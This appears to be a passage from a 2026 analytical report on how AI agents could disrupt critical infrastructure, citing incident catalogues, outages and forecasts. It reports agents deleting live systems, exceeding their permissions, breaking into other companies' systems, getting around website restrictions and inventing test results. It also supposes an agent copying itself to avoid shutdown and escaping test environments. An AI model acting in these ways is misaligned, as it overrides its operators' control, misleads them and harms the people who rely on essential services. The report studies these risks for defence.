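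Reports of such cases have become much more common. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, searched 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 in which an AI system harmed a company's live systems without any attacker. Only 27 of these cases came between January and November 2025, after which the number jumped. In 30 cases the agent interrupted a service or a physical operation, for example by freezing a fleet of robotaxis. Halamish and Tokarev think the jump happened because companies let agents do more without supervision, not because models became more capable. It could also have happened because many more people were using agents, and their figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Both work for Cyera, which sells protection against this kind of damage.

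Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. People seldom publicise a mistake that did nothing, so these figures don't show that 95% of agents' mistakes are harmful. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the catalogue to estimate failure rates. They also conclude that an agent could pass every case in a well-known security test and still delete a database unprompted, because an attacker sets off the failure in all 1,054 cases.

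The severity of many of these failures depends on backups. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users could not fully recover their data. Infrastructure companies usually keep better backups than individual programmers, but PocketOS also had backups, and the agent could reach them.

The link to larger outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents at its online shop involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause.

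Excessive permissions are probably common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

### Direct intrusion over the internet

An agent that breaks into a system from outside needs no contract, training or approval from the victim. The July incident in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face is the clearest example so far. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) notes that one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally. A model can therefore affect a victim before any customer can buy it. Claude's attempts to get around restrictions on real websites, which Anthropic reported in October, were less serious but also needed no approval from the sites.

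Some infrastructure is easy to reach. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over an internet-connected controller that still had its default password at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water supply continued. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam and left it open for about four hours, but no one was injured. People carried out both attacks, and neither needed much skill. An AI agent looking for computing power or a way around an obstacle could find equipment like this by accident.

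*Rogue AI Agents Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts* (Leeman, 2026) describes reports that large banks have detected unauthorised agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers may have given some of these agents their passwords, in which case the agents would be unauthorised by the bank but not misaligned. The bank has to deal with them either way, and its slow approval process offers no protection against agents it did not install.

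Severely damaging a grid would be much harder than opening one valve. An attacker would have to understand the equipment, reach many sites and defeat protective devices that work without a network connection. A capable agent might eventually do all of that and copy itself to avoid being shut down. A merely careless agent would probably do less damage, because it would have no reason to continue once the equipment was no longer in its way.

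### How friction slows defence

Integration friction also delays the people who repair software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the security flaws its AI models find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, only about 4% had a confirmed fix. Maintainers may have repaired others without updating the ledger, but even a published fix protects a computer only after its owner installs it.

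Little's law, a result from the study of queues, shows what faster discovery does to an owner that can't repair faster:

open flaws = new flaws per month × average months until repair

Suppose a chemical plant learns of two relevant flaws a month and can install fixes only during its yearly shutdown. Each flaw waits six months on average, so the plant has an average of 12 unfixed flaws. If AI triples the rate of discovery, that average rises to 36. To bring it back to 12, the plant would have to shut down every four months. Agents can help write and test the fixes, but the plant still has to shut down to install them.

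Legacy equipment is the hardest to repair. Its maker may no longer support it or even exist, and the owner may have no spare on which to test a fix. Owners can instead isolate the equipment from other networks, which also makes it harder for an agent to reach. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, 2026), so attackers are exploiting more flaws as the total grows. An agent could also try flaws that human attackers wouldn't bother with.

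Rushing upgrades and fixes can also cause failures. Between November 12 and 17, Microsoft's email failed for more than 450 million users, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every flight in the United States, several banks had trouble, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Parekh says most of the failures came from an upgrade or fix that went wrong. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed security upgrades, according to *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers* (Cooper, 2026). Claims Journal put insurers' losses from the Microsoft outage alone at $100 million to $700 million.

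AI may have contributed indirectly to these outages. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress the failures came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI models had found. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) also blames rushed fixes, along with years of neglected software. If these accounts are right, AI helped ground the country's aircraft without any agent touching the FAA's computers.

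The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, gave a different explanation on Fox News, saying he believed the cause was "the SI", meaning superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the*). The affected companies and agencies all blamed internal technical problems, so malfunction is the better-supported explanation. The disagreement still matters for warning time, because officials who can't agree within a week whether a misaligned AI grounded the country's flights may also fail to recognise a case in which one did.

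### Published forecasts

The most specific forecast is from Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, which predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its example is a model that misclassifies ordinary electricity demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner gives no probability and doesn't explain how it chose the date, so the forecast is best read as an informed guess. The example is also a malfunction rather than an alignment failure. It depends on AI that can disconnect customers without a person's approval, which CISA advises against.

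Halamish and Tokarev expect crude deletions to become rarer as companies add basic controls, while agents increasingly corrupt data in ways that nobody notices at once. For example, an agent might invent the results of a test it was supposed to run. In infrastructure, this could be worse than a deletion, because a utility notices a missing database within minutes but might rely on a false inspection record for years.

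Nobody has good data for calculating a probability. Incident catalogues record failures but not how often agents worked safely, and no misaligned agent is publicly known to have shut down a grid or a water system. The estimates below are therefore rough judgements. They assume that agents keep improving and that operators broadly follow the current guidance.

| Route | First clear alignment failure that interrupts an essential service | Likely severity of early cases | Worst plausible case |
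|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect access | 2027 or 2028 | Hours or days without a cloud, payment or booking service | A faulty update that stops many sectors at once for days or weeks |
| Direct intrusion | 2027 to 2030 | A local disruption that staff can handle manually | Coordinated, lasting damage by an agent that resists removal |
| Approved use | Late 2020s in transport and health care, 2030s in grids and water | One fleet, hospital or plant | A shared fault in the controllers of a whole region |

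Alignment failures will probably first reach critical infrastructure indirectly, through its suppliers. Companies already give agents the necessary credentials, agents have already deleted live systems, and one supplier can serve thousands of infrastructure operators. The AWS outage, which affected a cost-tracking tool, may have been an early and harmless case. To cause a serious failure, the same kind of agent would only need access to a more important system.

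Direct intrusion could still come first, and it has the worst possible outcome, because nobody at the victim's organisation would know the agent or have a way to turn it off. It would be more likely to come first if more models broke out of their test environments, if they began to keep access after finishing a task, or if tests showed that they could operate unfamiliar industrial equipment. It would be less likely to if laboratories reliably blocked such actions as they happened and operators took their controllers off the public internet.

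The estimate for approved use would move earlier if suppliers began selling controllers with language models that act without human approval, or if a shortage of engineers led regulators to allow such controllers. A power company giving an agent authority to switch off supply would be a clearer sign than any number of pilot projects in its offices. The estimate for indirect access would move later if major software suppliers required a person to approve each release and sent every update to a small group of machines first, as CrowdStrike has done with its threat files since 2024.
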